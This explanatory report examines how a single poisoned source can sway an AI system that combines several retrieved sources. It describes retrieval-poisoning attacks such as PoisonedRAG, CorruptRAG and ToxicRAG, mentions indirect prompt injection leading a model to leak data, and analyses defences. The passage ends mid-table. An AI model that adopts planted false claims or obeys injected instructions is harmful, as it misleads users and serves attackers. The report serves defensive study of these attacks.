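# How one poisoned source can contaminate an AI system's answer when several sources are combined

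## How an AI system turns several sources into one answer

A large language model writes text from patterns it learned in training, and that training has gaps and goes out of date. Many AI products therefore fetch documents for each question and have the model answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For example, a search assistant reads web pages, and a company's support chatbot reads the company's manuals. The places a system fetches from are its sources, and combining material from several of them into one answer is called aggregation. The answer is usually more current and specific than one the model could write alone. But strangers write part of what the model reads, and some may want to change the answer.

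### One question through a RAG system

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" as its running example. The system that answers it has a database of texts, a retriever that searches the database, and a language model. The operator fills the database from sources such as Wikipedia, news sites and financial documents before anyone asks a question. One database that Zou and colleagues tested held 2,681,468 texts.

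Whole documents are unwieldy, so the system splits them into passages called chunks. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the documentation for the company's search service, gives a default chunk size of 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with each chunk overlapping the next by 400. A sentence in the middle of a long file therefore normally appears in two chunks, so one document can supply the same claim twice.

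The retriever then ranks the chunks. A neural network called an encoder turns the question and every chunk into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever scores each chunk by how close its list is to the question's and keeps the k highest scorers, the "top k". In OpenAI's example, a question about when "we" went to the moon scores 65% similarity with a sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969, although the two share no keywords. OpenAI's service returns at most 10 results by default, and developers can raise the limit to 50. The model may therefore receive only a handful of texts from a database of millions. The score measures only relevance, so a false sentence about OpenAI's chief executive can score as high as a true one.

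The last step before the answer is concatenation. The system pastes the chosen passages one after another into a single prompt, together with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, write it as

r = LLM(i ⊕ q ⊕ p₁ ⊕ … ⊕ pₖ)

where i is the instruction, q the question, p₁ to pₖ the passages and r the response, and ⊕ simply means joining texts end to end. If one of the passages gives Sam Altman as chief executive since 2019, the model answers "Sam Altman".

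### Web-search assistants and deep-research agents

Unlike the system above, which searches a fixed collection once per question, a web-search assistant searches the live web and often runs several searches. Google's guide for website owners, *AI features and your website*, describes how this works in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the Google Search features that write an answer for the user. The model generates a batch of related queries, a technique Google calls query fan-out. For someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the batch might include searches for the best herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. Google describes the searches as running "across subtopics and data sources", so the answer can draw on material the user didn't specifically ask for.

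A deep-research agent plans an investigation, runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), puts the number of retrieval rounds at tens to hundreds, and Google's *AI in Search* mentions hundreds of searches for the company's Deep Search feature. The survey divides the work into retrieval, planning, evidence integration and report generation, but the agent loops through these stages. What it has just read shapes what it searches for next, so a page it fetches early can redirect the rest of the investigation.

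Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a design in which a lead agent analyses the question, saves a plan to memory and starts subagents, typically three to five at once, that search in parallel. The subagents send back condensed findings, and the lead agent decides whether it needs more. When it has enough, a separate citation agent uses the report and the documents to determine where citations belong. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a variant in which reader agents extract information from documents and an aggregator agent merges the extracts into a "mini-report". Each piece of evidence keeps an identifier derived from its web address, which the writer uses to build the bibliography. In both designs, the final text is based largely on notes about the pages, so a model has usually condensed a poisoned page before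 its claim reaches the report.

The number of pages retrieved varies widely between systems. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) ran the same 176 questions through three openly available research systems. STORM retrieved an average of 28.4 distinct web addresses per question, Co-STORM 12.5 and OmniThink 5.9. The systems also trim the retrieved text differently, so the number of pages retrieved is a poor guide to how much of each page the model saw. Co-STORM joins all the retrieved text and cuts it off at 1,000 words per turn of its internal dialogue, while STORM cuts off at 4,000 words. OmniThink breaks pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and passes on the three best matches for each section of the report.

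### Sources, records and origins

Besides websites, an AI system's sources can include databases, scrapers (programs that copy text off web pages), data feeds and software tools. Google's AI answers can include product listings and local business details, which merchants supply through feeds and business profiles. Anthropic's research system searches the web, the user's Google Workspace and anything else the user has connected, including tool servers (programs that give a model access to outside services and data). Text from a tool server goes into the prompt, just as text from a web search does. Luo and colleagues name search services, crawlers and tool servers as suppliers that an attacker might control, but none of the 34 studies at the core of their survey had examined that kind of attack.

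A record is one retrieved item as the model receives it, such as a passage, a search snippet or the output of a tool. An origin is the person, measurement or document that the claim in a record first came from. Suppose a company issues a press release saying that its new battery lasts 20 hours. Five news sites reprint the release, and an assistant retrieves all five pages. The assistant now has five sources and five records, but only one origin. If the company measured badly or lied, all five pages are wrong.

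*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes this rule in its grading instructions, under which outlets that republish the same press release share a single "evidence root". However, claims on the same page can have different origins. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) note in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that two articles can share a measurement for one claim and contain independently produced evidence for another. If one of the five reporters had also tested the battery at home, that test result would have its own origin.

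Copying of this sort is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a duplicate detector over 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher. Their sample held only about 28% of the full collection, so it left out the matches for many copied articles, and in a separate test the detector missed every article that a language model had reworded. Press releases were a minor cause, and a wire story printed in dozens of local papers is more typical. Of 150 matched pairs they classified, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 8 came from press releases, and 27 were false matches.

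### What poisoning is

A poisoned source contains false or manipulative content that someone has added to change an AI system's answer. The attacker does not have to own the source. Zou and colleagues mention attackers editing Wikipedia, posting fake news, or hosting a malicious website, and an insider adding texts to a company's private database.

The content can be a false statement offered as evidence. In the running example, the attacker adds a text stating that Tim Cook, who became head of Apple in 2011, is the chief executive of OpenAI. The text contains no instructions to the model. The retriever selects the text as relevant, the system pastes it into the prompt, and a model that follows its instruction to answer from the passages may well reply "Tim Cook".

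Alternatively, the attacker can hide instructions to the model inside the content. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call this indirect prompt injection. The instructions sit in a web page, an email or a tool's output, which the application adds to the prompt. The model then has to distinguish its operator's instructions from the attacker's in the same stream of text. An injected instruction can dictate the answer or make the model do something else, such as leak private data.

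The following sections deal mainly with false statements, which are arguably harder to catch than injected instructions. As Zou and colleagues point out, earlier studies detected injected instructions with few errors, whereas a false sentence about a chief executive looks like any other sentence about one. Both forms act while the system is answering and leave the model itself unchanged. Poisoning the training data, by contrast, alters what the model learns. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) investigates this kind of poisoning through content planted on ordinary websites.

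### Why it matters that all the records share one prompt

When sources are concatenated, the model receives them as one long text. The boundaries between sources are just more text, and any passage can affect any part of the answer. No rule gives the sources equal weight, as a vote among five sources would by giving each a fifth. How much weight each source carries depends on tendencies the model learned in training, which researchers can only determine by experiment.

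Liu and colleagues tested whether splitting the same evidence into more records gives it more influence on a model's answer. They took 160 words of evidence for one side of a question and, without changing the words or their order, presented them as either a single record or four records of 40 words each. Across four small open models and two sets of questions, splitting the text into four raised the probability share of the answer it supported by between 10 and 33 percentage points. The effect was in the same direction in a stricter version of the test, which held the number of slots, the headings and the total length constant.

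Repetition and framing can also affect which source a model follows. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models prefer some types of source when records conflict, but that repeating the less credible source's claim can reverse the preference. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 4 model on pairs of conflicting documents and found that framing a document as an official guideline or a fresh update affected the answer more than placing it first or last. That test used only 13 items and short prompts, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Still, someone who controls a source can choose its framing and can often repeat its claim.

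A designer can cap each record's influence by having the model read the records separately and then combining the answers, as Xiang and colleagues do. Ordinary concatenation, where the model reads all the records together, doesn't cap any record's influence.

### Exposure, adoption and attack success

To change an answer, a poisoned record has to get past the retriever and then has to sway the model. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and it helps to measure them separately. Exposure is the event that poisoned content reaches the model. The adoption rate is the share of exposed answers that take over the poisoned claim. The attack success rate is the share of all tested questions on which the attacker's answer comes out, whether or not the system retrieved the poison. As long as the claim never turns up in an answer without exposure,

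attack success rate = exposure rate × adoption rate

Zhang and colleagues simulated an attacker who adds about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search snippet of one frequently retrieved page. They altered the search results before the agent received them and did not change the live web. Co-STORM received the poisoned snippet in 60.6% of runs, and the invented name appeared in 30.7% of all reports. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an adoption rate of about 51%.

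Low exposure or low adoption alone can make the attack fail, and the remedies would be quite different. On questions about muscle-building supplements, the attack had almost no exposure because few pages open to public contributions appeared repeatedly in the searches. On questions about cryptocurrency, the poison reached the agents, but they named the invented currency in at most 30% of exposed runs. When a laboratory test places the poisoned record directly in the prompt, exposure is certain, so the attack success rate equals the adoption rate.

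Studies also differ on what counts as adoption, so their attack success rates are comparable only if they score answers the same way. The simplest method is to search the answer for the attacker's phrase, but an answer may contain the phrase only to reject it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared phrase search with a second language model acting as judge, using the same 100 answers from an undefended system whose database held one poisoned passage per question. The phrase occurred in 60 answers, but the judge classified only 35 as endorsing the false claim and 9 as uncertain. *ToxicRAG* (2026) applies the stricter rule, under which an answer has to present the false claim as true. Some attacks aim to stop the system from answering rather than to produce a particular answer. For those, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang,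 Xin and colleagues, 2025) counts a refusal as a success.

There are three views on how adding sources affects the risk of a poisoned answer. The first is that each added source raises the risk, because it gives an attacker another place to plant a poisoned record, and one may be enough. The second is that added sources lower the risk, because the true records outweigh the false one. The third is that the number of sources matters less than the number of independent origins behind them, so five reprints of one press release protect an answer no better than the release alone.

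## The case that every added source adds risk

In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could get in, and engineers try to keep it small. Zou and colleagues call the database of a RAG system a "new and practical attack surface", since a model that answers from memory has no database for an outsider to tamper with. Each source that feeds the database enlarges that surface. An operator who connects a news feed, a wiki and a forum now depends on the news agency's staff and on everyone with an account on the wiki or forum. An attacker only has to get false content into one of the three, and can choose the one with the weakest checks.

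### How the risk grows with the number of sources

Suppose that each of n sources has the same chance p of being poisoned on a given question, and that the sources are independent of each other. One source is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is poisoned is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of five sources independently has a 10% chance of being poisoned, the chance that all five are clean is 0.9^5, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one is poisoned, compared with 10% for a system that uses a single source. But if all five sources republish the same feed, they are either all clean or all poisoned, and the chance stays at 10%.

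The 10% figure is only an illustration. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, but that estimate doesn't measure how many documents anyone has actually poisoned.

Real sources also differ in how easy they are to poison, and the easiest one adds the most to the combined risk. If four well-guarded sources each have a 1% chance of being poisoned, the chance that at least one is poisoned is 3.9%. Adding one open forum with a 30% chance raises it to 33%.

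If every source contributes a record to the prompt, the formula above gives the exposure. Multiplying it by the adoption rate, a, gives the total risk:

risk with n sources = [1 − (1 − p)^n] × a

When a system uses only one source, nothing in the prompt contradicts it, so we can assume that a poisoned source always determines the answer. The risk is then p, the probability that the source is poisoned. The assumption is reasonable because when all five records in the prompt were planted, Zou and colleagues got the attacker's answer on 93% to 100% of questions.

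When poisoning is rare, two sources are hardly ever poisoned at once, and 1 − (1 − p)^n is close to n × p. Dividing the risk with n sources by the risk with one then gives a simple rule:

risk with n sources ÷ risk with one source ≈ n × a

Five sources with an adoption rate of 60% carry about three times the risk of one source. The two systems are equally risky when the adoption rate a is about 1/n, which is 20% for five sources. At p = 10%, the exact break-even rate is 10% divided by 41%, or 24%. If the model adopts the poisoned claim more often than that, the five-source system is riskier.

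| Sources | Chance of at least one poisoned, p = 10% | Break-even adoption rate | Chance of at least one poisoned, p = 1% | Break-even adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| 5 | 41% | 24% | 4.9% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 15% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 11% | 18% | 5.5% |

The adoption rate for a single poisoned source among clean ones matters most. If each of five sources has an independent 10% chance of being poisoned, exactly one is poisoned in about 80% of the cases where any is.

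This position depends on how a changes as sources are added. If a stays the same, the risk keeps rising until exposure is nearly certain. If the model picked one source at random and repeated it, the risk would be p however many sources there were. If a falls faster than it would under random choice, as it would under a majority vote, extra sources make the system safer. Arithmetic alone can establish that exposure rises, but finding out how a changes takes experiments.

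### PoisonedRAG, the starting point

PoisonedRAG first circulated in February 2024 and appeared at a security conference in August 2025. Zou and colleagues describe its attack as the first of its kind on RAG. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds five short texts to the database. Each text has one part that gets the retriever to select it and another, about 30 words long, that contains the false claim. The attacker cannot read the database or query the system's model. In the harder "black-box" version, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever.

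They tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three standard collections. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, with databases of 2.7 million and 5.2 million texts, and MS-MARCO draws on 8.8 million texts from web pages found through Bing. With PaLM 2, a Google model that is no longer available, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. On a database of 21 million Wikipedia passages, its success rates were 94% to 100%. Against an agent that searches in several steps, they were 52% to 72%.

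The attacker planted only five texts among millions, but they made up nearly all of what reached the model, because the system retrieved just five texts per question. On Natural Questions 96% of the retrieved texts were planted, and on HotpotQA practically all of them were. These success rates are therefore strong evidence about exposure, but little evidence about what a model does when a false source has to compete with true ones.

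Zou and colleagues come closer to that question in an appendix, where they put only one planted text among the five. The attack still succeeded on 35% to 54% of questions, depending on the collection and on whether the attacker knew the retriever. These rates are above the 24% break-even rate. At p = 10%, they would mean a total risk of 14% to 22% with five sources, compared with 10% for one. But the other four texts did not necessarily contain the right answer, so the model often had one false text and only one or two true ones.

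The attack is also hard to notice. Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned system 1,000 unrelated questions, and the black-box attack changed none of the answers, so an operator who spot-checks ordinary questions would probably see nothing wrong.

### Attacks with a single planted document

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that planting enough texts to outnumber the true ones is expensive and likely to attract attention. They checked 50 questions from Natural Questions on a clean system and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five texts supported the right answer, so five planted texts would easily outnumber those. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, plants one text per question, which presents the correct answer as out of date to try to discredit the true texts.

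A later single-document attack, *AdversarialCoT* (2026), targets models that reason step by step. It uses a document that contains a misleading chain of reasoning, and it improved success rates by up to 23% over earlier methods.

*ToxicRAG*, from September 2026, presents an attack that plants a document with a made-up story about new findings overturning the accepted answer. The document attributes the false answer to several authorities. The tests ran four small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of the three collections. The system again retrieved five texts per question. All the attacks in the comparison, including PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, could plant only one document per question.

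ToxicRAG succeeded on 86% to 91% of the Natural Questions items, 74% to 80% of the HotpotQA items and 61% to 63% of the MS-MARCO items. PoisonedRAG, limited to one document, succeeded on 22% to 46% across the three collections. ToxicRAG had the highest success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection and tied for the highest in the other.

The two highest sets of results come from very small databases. For Natural Questions, the system searched only 115 to 127 genuine passages, alongside 100 planted documents. That is little more than one relevant genuine passage per question. Nearly half of the retrieved texts were planted, many probably for other questions. HotpotQA had 200 genuine passages and a similar problem.

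MS-MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, is the fairer test, and its lower success rate is in some ways more worrying. Planted text appeared among the top five for only 66% of the questions, usually as a single text. Since the attack succeeded on at least 61% of all questions, the models must have adopted the false claim more than 90% of the time when they saw it. By the n × a rule, five sources would then carry about four and a half times the risk of one.

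The exact figures may not be reliable, however, because each comes from a single run. Two runs with the same model and nominally the same settings scored 88% and 71% on Natural Questions. That 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the best earlier attack, which was at most 11 points.

### Retesting the attacks with splitting and reranking

Many RAG systems do more than the ones in these tests. They split documents into chunks and often use a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each passage the first search found and keeps only the best few. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues reran earlier attacks in June 2026 on a system with both steps, using the same three question collections and six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

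| Attack | Success with simple retrieval | Success with splitting and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP, the new attack by Nie and colleagues | 90–96% | 89–96% |

According to Nie and colleagues, the collapse happens because the older attacks make a whole document look relevant, but the system searches and ranks pieces of it. Splitting the document can separate the part that matches the question from the part that contains the false claim. With chunks of 128 characters, the best piece of a typical PoisonedRAG document kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question, while a piece needed about 70% to get through the reranker reliably. Rerankers also favour passages that make sense on their own and answer the question directly, and many of the fragments did neither.

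Their own attack, CRCP, accounts for both splitting and reranking. The attacker writes passages that still make sense when cut up, and tunes them on open models similar to the ones in the target system. This takes more skill and computing power than PoisonedRAG, but splitting and reranking hardly weaken the attack. Four published defences reduced its success rate only to between 65% and 86%. So the reply applies to several particular attacks but doesn't rule out an effective one.

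Ordinary systems may also break up the older attacks less thoroughly than the one in the experiment did. Its chunks were 128 to 512 characters long, or roughly 20 to 85 words. OpenAI's default chunk size is 800 tokens, or around 600 words, so a planted text with 30 words of false content would normally fit whole into one chunk.

Reranking without such fine splitting seems to offer much less protection. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks against a reranker in August 2026. PoisonedRAG, with ten planted texts per question, succeeded on 62% to 69% of questions across three open models. The CorruptRAG test used a single planted text in the full HotpotQA database, which has a realistic size of over five million documents. The attack succeeded on 82% of questions with GPT-5.4-mini and 49% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Both results are well above the break-even rate, though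 these are small commercial models and larger ones may do better.

Jung and colleagues point out that these attacks repeat the user's question in the planted text, which makes the text look highly relevant to a reranker but also makes it easy to catch. A simple filter that discarded retrieved texts closely matching the question cut the success rate of every older attack they tested to below 12%. Their own attack avoids the repetition and got past the filter on 26% to 78% of questions with the open models, though it used ten planted texts.

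### What the retests change in the argument

Splitting, reranking and filtering mostly reduce p, the chance that a poisoned text reaches the model. If they stop five out of six planted texts, p falls from 10% to 1.7%, and the risk is much smaller for any number of sources. But the comparison between five sources and one barely changes, so these steps don't make a many-source system safer than a one-source system that also uses them. The break-even adoption rate even drops slightly, from 24% to 21%, because the n × a rule becomes more accurate as poisoning gets rarer.

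The formula also assumes that every source gets its own place in the prompt, which weakens the argument when a retriever passes on only the five best texts. An honest source then competes with the poisoned one for those five places and can push it out.

The benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. They enlarged the question collections in two steps by adding more texts that gave the correct answer, and measured the attacks again with GPT-4o-mini. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% and then to 3%. The success rate of the stronger version of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. Part of the drop occurred because the system retrieved far fewer of the planted texts. On MS-MARCO, CorruptRAG still succeeded on 44% of questions after the larger expansion.

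Those added texts all answered the attacker's chosen question correctly, but an operator can't expect that of every new source. A source that doesn't address the question displaces no poisoned text, and it still adds the risk that someone will poison it.

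## The case that added sources outvote a poisoned one

People who favour more sources can accept that each one adds exposure to poisoning and still argue that honest sources can outvote a poisoned one. If four honest sources name Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive and a poisoned one names Tim Cook, a sensible reader believes the four. On this view, an operator who drops honest sources to shrink the attack surface loses the protection they give.

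The idea is older than language models. *Data-Intensive Question Answering* (Brill, Lin and colleagues, 2001) described a Microsoft system that combined many uncertain guesses into a more reliable one by using the repetition of answers across the web. *Web Question Answering* (Dumais, Banko and colleagues, 2002) reported that its system became much more accurate as it analysed more matching passages. Accidental errors tend to scatter over many wrong answers, so the right one stands out. But an attacker can make several pages agree on the same wrong answer.

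### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical basis for the argument is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives a modern statement of it. A group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and one of the answers is correct. The theorem has two conditions:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability c of being right, and c is above one half.
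- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on how likely the others are to be right.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

Adding two voters to an odd-sized group shows why. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote. In that case, we can treat the other votes as cancelling out, which leaves one deciding voter. The newcomers turn a wrong result into a right one with probability (1 − c)c², and a right result into a wrong one with probability c(1 − c)². The first probability is larger whenever c is above one half. With c = 0.9, the two are 0.081 and 0.009, so the newcomers are nine times as likely to correct a wrong result as to overturn a right one. If c is below one half, the second probability is larger, and adding voters makes the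 group less accurate.

Most questions people ask an AI system have more than two possible answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that the most popular answer also becomes reliable in large groups, as long as each voter is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one. Each voter's chance of being right can then be well below one half.

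### Five sources under a majority vote

Suppose again that each of five sources has an independent 10% chance of being poisoned. The system gives the answer that most of its sources support. Assume that every honest source reports the truth, which is generous to the defender, and that all the poisoned sources agree on one falsehood. That agreement is the worst case, because poisoned sources that contradicted each other would split their votes.

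The attacker now needs at least three of the five sources. Adding up the chances of exactly three, four and five gives

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or 0.86%, against 10% for a system with a single source. So the same five sources that raise exposure from 10% to 41% cut the risk of a poisoned answer to less than a tenth of what it was.

| Sources | At least one poisoned, p = 10% | Majority poisoned, p = 10% | Majority poisoned, p = 30% |
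|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.86% | 16% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.27% | 13% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.09% | 10% |

The case for fewer sources depended on the adoption rate, because five sources are safer than one only if that rate is below 24%. Under a majority vote, the adoption rate is zero when one or two of the five sources are poisoned and 100% when three or more are. The average over all cases with at least one poisoned source is about 2%.

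A vote also limits the harm from the weakest source. Four well-guarded sources, each with a 1% chance of being poisoned, plus an open forum with a 30% chance, gave a 33% chance that at least one was poisoned. But the chance that a majority of the five is poisoned is only 0.018%, less than a fiftieth of the 1% risk of relying on one well-guarded source alone.

Outvoting stops working as a protection when each source is more likely than not to be poisoned. If each source has a 60% chance of being poisoned, a majority of five is poisoned 68% of the time, so using a single source is safer. Poisoning could be this common on an obscure question if an attacker has published most of the pages about it.

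Honest documents can push planted ones out of the retrieved set, and they may also override those that reach the prompt. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which presents a detector for such attacks, suggests this second effect for prompts with 5 poisoned documents and either 5 or 15 naturally retrieved ones. It offers the effect as an explanation but does not measure it.

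### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure how much bad data a method of combining numbers can tolerate by its breakdown value, or breakdown point. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) defines this as the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to push the result arbitrarily far from its original value.

Their example has five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. The mean is 6.29 and the median, the middle value after sorting, is 6.28. Suppose someone misplaces the decimal point and records the fourth measurement as 63.1. The mean rises to 17.65, while the median stays at 6.28. Recording it as 631 would raise the mean to about 131 and still not change the median. Whatever the fourth number is, the median stays between 6.27 and 6.28.

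A single bad value can move a mean without limit, so the mean's breakdown point, the share of bad values needed to do this, is 1/n. That is 20% with five values, and it shrinks towards zero as the data grow. The median's breakdown point is about 50%, the highest possible, since no method can recover the truth if most of the data are corrupt. A majority vote among named answers resembles the median in this respect, because a minority of false votes, however extreme, leaves the result unchanged.

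The bad value also distorts a common test for finding it, which flags any value more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. In the corrupted data, 63.1 is only 1.79 standard deviations away, because it has pulled the mean towards itself and inflated the standard deviation. Measured from the median with a similarly robust measure of spread, its score is 1,277.5. An operator with a single source has nothing to compare it with. Extra sources can therefore help identify a poisoned one, provided the comparison doesn't rely on statistics that the bad value has already shifted.

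When a language model reads concatenated records, its answer might be unaffected by an outlier, like a median, or shift a little with every record, like a mean. It might also follow the most persuasive record, in which case one poisoned record could be enough to make the answer wrong. The model calculates neither a median nor a mean, so finding out how it combines records requires experiments that put true and false records in the same prompt.

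### What an operator loses by using fewer sources

Relying on a single source also has practical drawbacks. The system repeats that source's errors, whether or not anyone planted them, and it must guess or leave a question unanswered when the source doesn't cover it.

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, measured this trade-off at Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The service was preparing for Iceland's August 2026 referendum on reopening membership talks. The researchers generated 287 questions from the public debate and had Google's Gemini models answer each one twice, once using about 670 vetted articles from the service's own archive and once using open web search with an instruction to prefer reputable sites. Five social science students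 with a background in European affairs produced 551 evaluations of 449 answers.

The reviewers judged that 91.5% of the web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of the archive answers. Among the 179 questions for which they reviewed both versions, only the web answer addressed the question in 82 cases, and only the archive answer did in 8. Most archive answers that didn't address the question were statements that the model lacked the information, which is much safer than a false answer. The gap would probably be smaller with a well-maintained archive, since the articles in this one dated from 2011 to 2013 and the questions were about a debate in 2026.

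The web was broader but had weaker sources. Reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers. They flagged a source in only 6% of the archive answers, but the figures aren't directly comparable because reviewers could flag an archive article only for being out of date.

These results give a rough check on the exposure formula. The web answers cited 5.8 sources on average, and reviewers flagged about 10% of the citations. If the flags were independent, about 46% of answers would contain at least one. The observed share was lower, at 35%, partly because flagged sources tended to appear in the same answers. But a flagged source is not necessarily poisoned. The most common complaints were about partisan outlets and opinion pieces, and nobody had planted anything for the test.

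Among the evaluations in which the answer addressed the question, reviewers rated 89% of archive answers and 85% of web answers factually accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. So the weaker sources did not obviously make the answers less accurate, although the two groups covered different questions.

An operator could let the model search the whole web but tell it which sites to trust. Einarsson and colleagues tested this by running the web searches with and without a list of preferred sites in the instructions. The list raised the share of citations that went to those sites from 12% to only 21%.

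### Do more documents produce better answers?

Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested the benefit of extra documents under tighter control. They used 1,900 questions about invented events, so the models could not answer from memory. They gave four open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, one to five documents per question. The documents were exact copies of one text, paraphrases of it, or different texts from five genres: news, social media, corporate material, encyclopedia articles and blogs. They had first used GPT-4o to confirm that each original document was enough alone to answer its question.

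| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five different documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

Adding different documents raised the share of correct answers by 11 to 24 percentage points, while adding copies and paraphrases made little difference. The gain also appeared on 252 questions for which none of the documents contained the answer's wording. On these, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five different ones.

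This is good evidence that a varied set of sources improves answers when all of them are honest. It is weaker evidence for outvoting, since none of the documents supported a false answer. The gain may have come mostly from one especially clear document rather than from agreement between documents. The models found some genres much easier to use than others, and a set of five always included an encyclopedia article. In a separate comparison on a larger set of questions, the 8-billion-parameter model got 84.6% correct with an encyclopedia article alone, close to the 87.8% it got with all five genres. If one clear document explains most of the gain, an attacker who writes a clear false document could benefit in the same way.

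Operators can't necessarily get these gains by switching on a diversity setting, either. Many retrieval tools offer one, which lowers a passage's score if it resembles those already chosen. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Balance*, found that such methods help when near-duplicates crowd the results and the question needs several pieces of evidence. One question needed an article on the 1925 Birthday Honours and another on George V, but ordinary retrieval returned the Birthday Honours lists of five years. When the results contained few duplicates, diversifying made them worse, because it replaced relevant passages with less relevant ones.

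### The conditions for outvoting

The arithmetic of the majority vote applies only to a system that really counts votes, which ordinary concatenation does not do.

Outvoting a poisoned source also requires each source to have exactly one vote. Liu and colleagues found that splitting one source's text into four records increases its influence. When they instead merged passages from four different sources into a single record, the probability share of the answer those passages supported fell by 9 to 32 percentage points, although the words were the same. In a stricter test with invented products, the share fell by 3 to 16 points in three models and rose slightly in the fourth. A site that fills four places in the prompt may therefore count for more than a site that fills one, unless the designer enforces equal votes.

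Honest sources must also address the question to outvote a poisoned one. Suppose that each of the five sources still has a 10% chance of being poisoned, but that an honest source contains an answer only half the time. A poisoned source always contains one, because the attacker wrote it for this question. If the system breaks ties at random, the false answer wins 12% of the time, slightly more than the 10% for a single source. However, the five-source system gives the right answer 86% of the time, compared with 45% for the single source, which often has no answer. Of the answers users receive, 12% are poisoned with five sources and 18% with one. Which system is safer therefore depends on whether leaving a question unanswered does any harm.

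Finally, the sources must be independent. If all five take their claim from one origin, the chance of a poisoned majority goes back up from 0.86% to 10%.

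## The case that independent origins matter more than the number of sources

A majority vote among five sources can lose its value even if only three of them share an origin. Suppose an assistant retrieves five records, of which three are reprints of one news-agency story and the other two have separate origins. Each of the three origins has a 10% chance of being poisoned. A poisoned agency story gives the false claim three of the five votes, enough to win, while the other two records alone can give it at most two. The chance of a poisoned majority is therefore 10%, the same as with a single source, compared with 0.86% for five independent sources.

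People who hold this third view say that counting records is misleading because records are easy to copy. They would rather count how many origins an attacker must corrupt to control a majority, which is three with five independent sources and one in the news-agency example. Copying is common enough for this to matter, since nearly a fifth of the news articles that Metales and colleagues examined had a near-copy at another outlet. An assistant whose searches keep returning the same pages has a similar problem.

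### One vote per origin

An operator who knew where each claim came from could give each origin one vote. The table compares this with giving each source one vote, assuming each origin has a 10% chance of being poisoned and ties are broken at random.

| Five records | Separate origins | Poisoned answer, one vote per record | Poisoned answer, one vote per origin |
|---|---|---|---|
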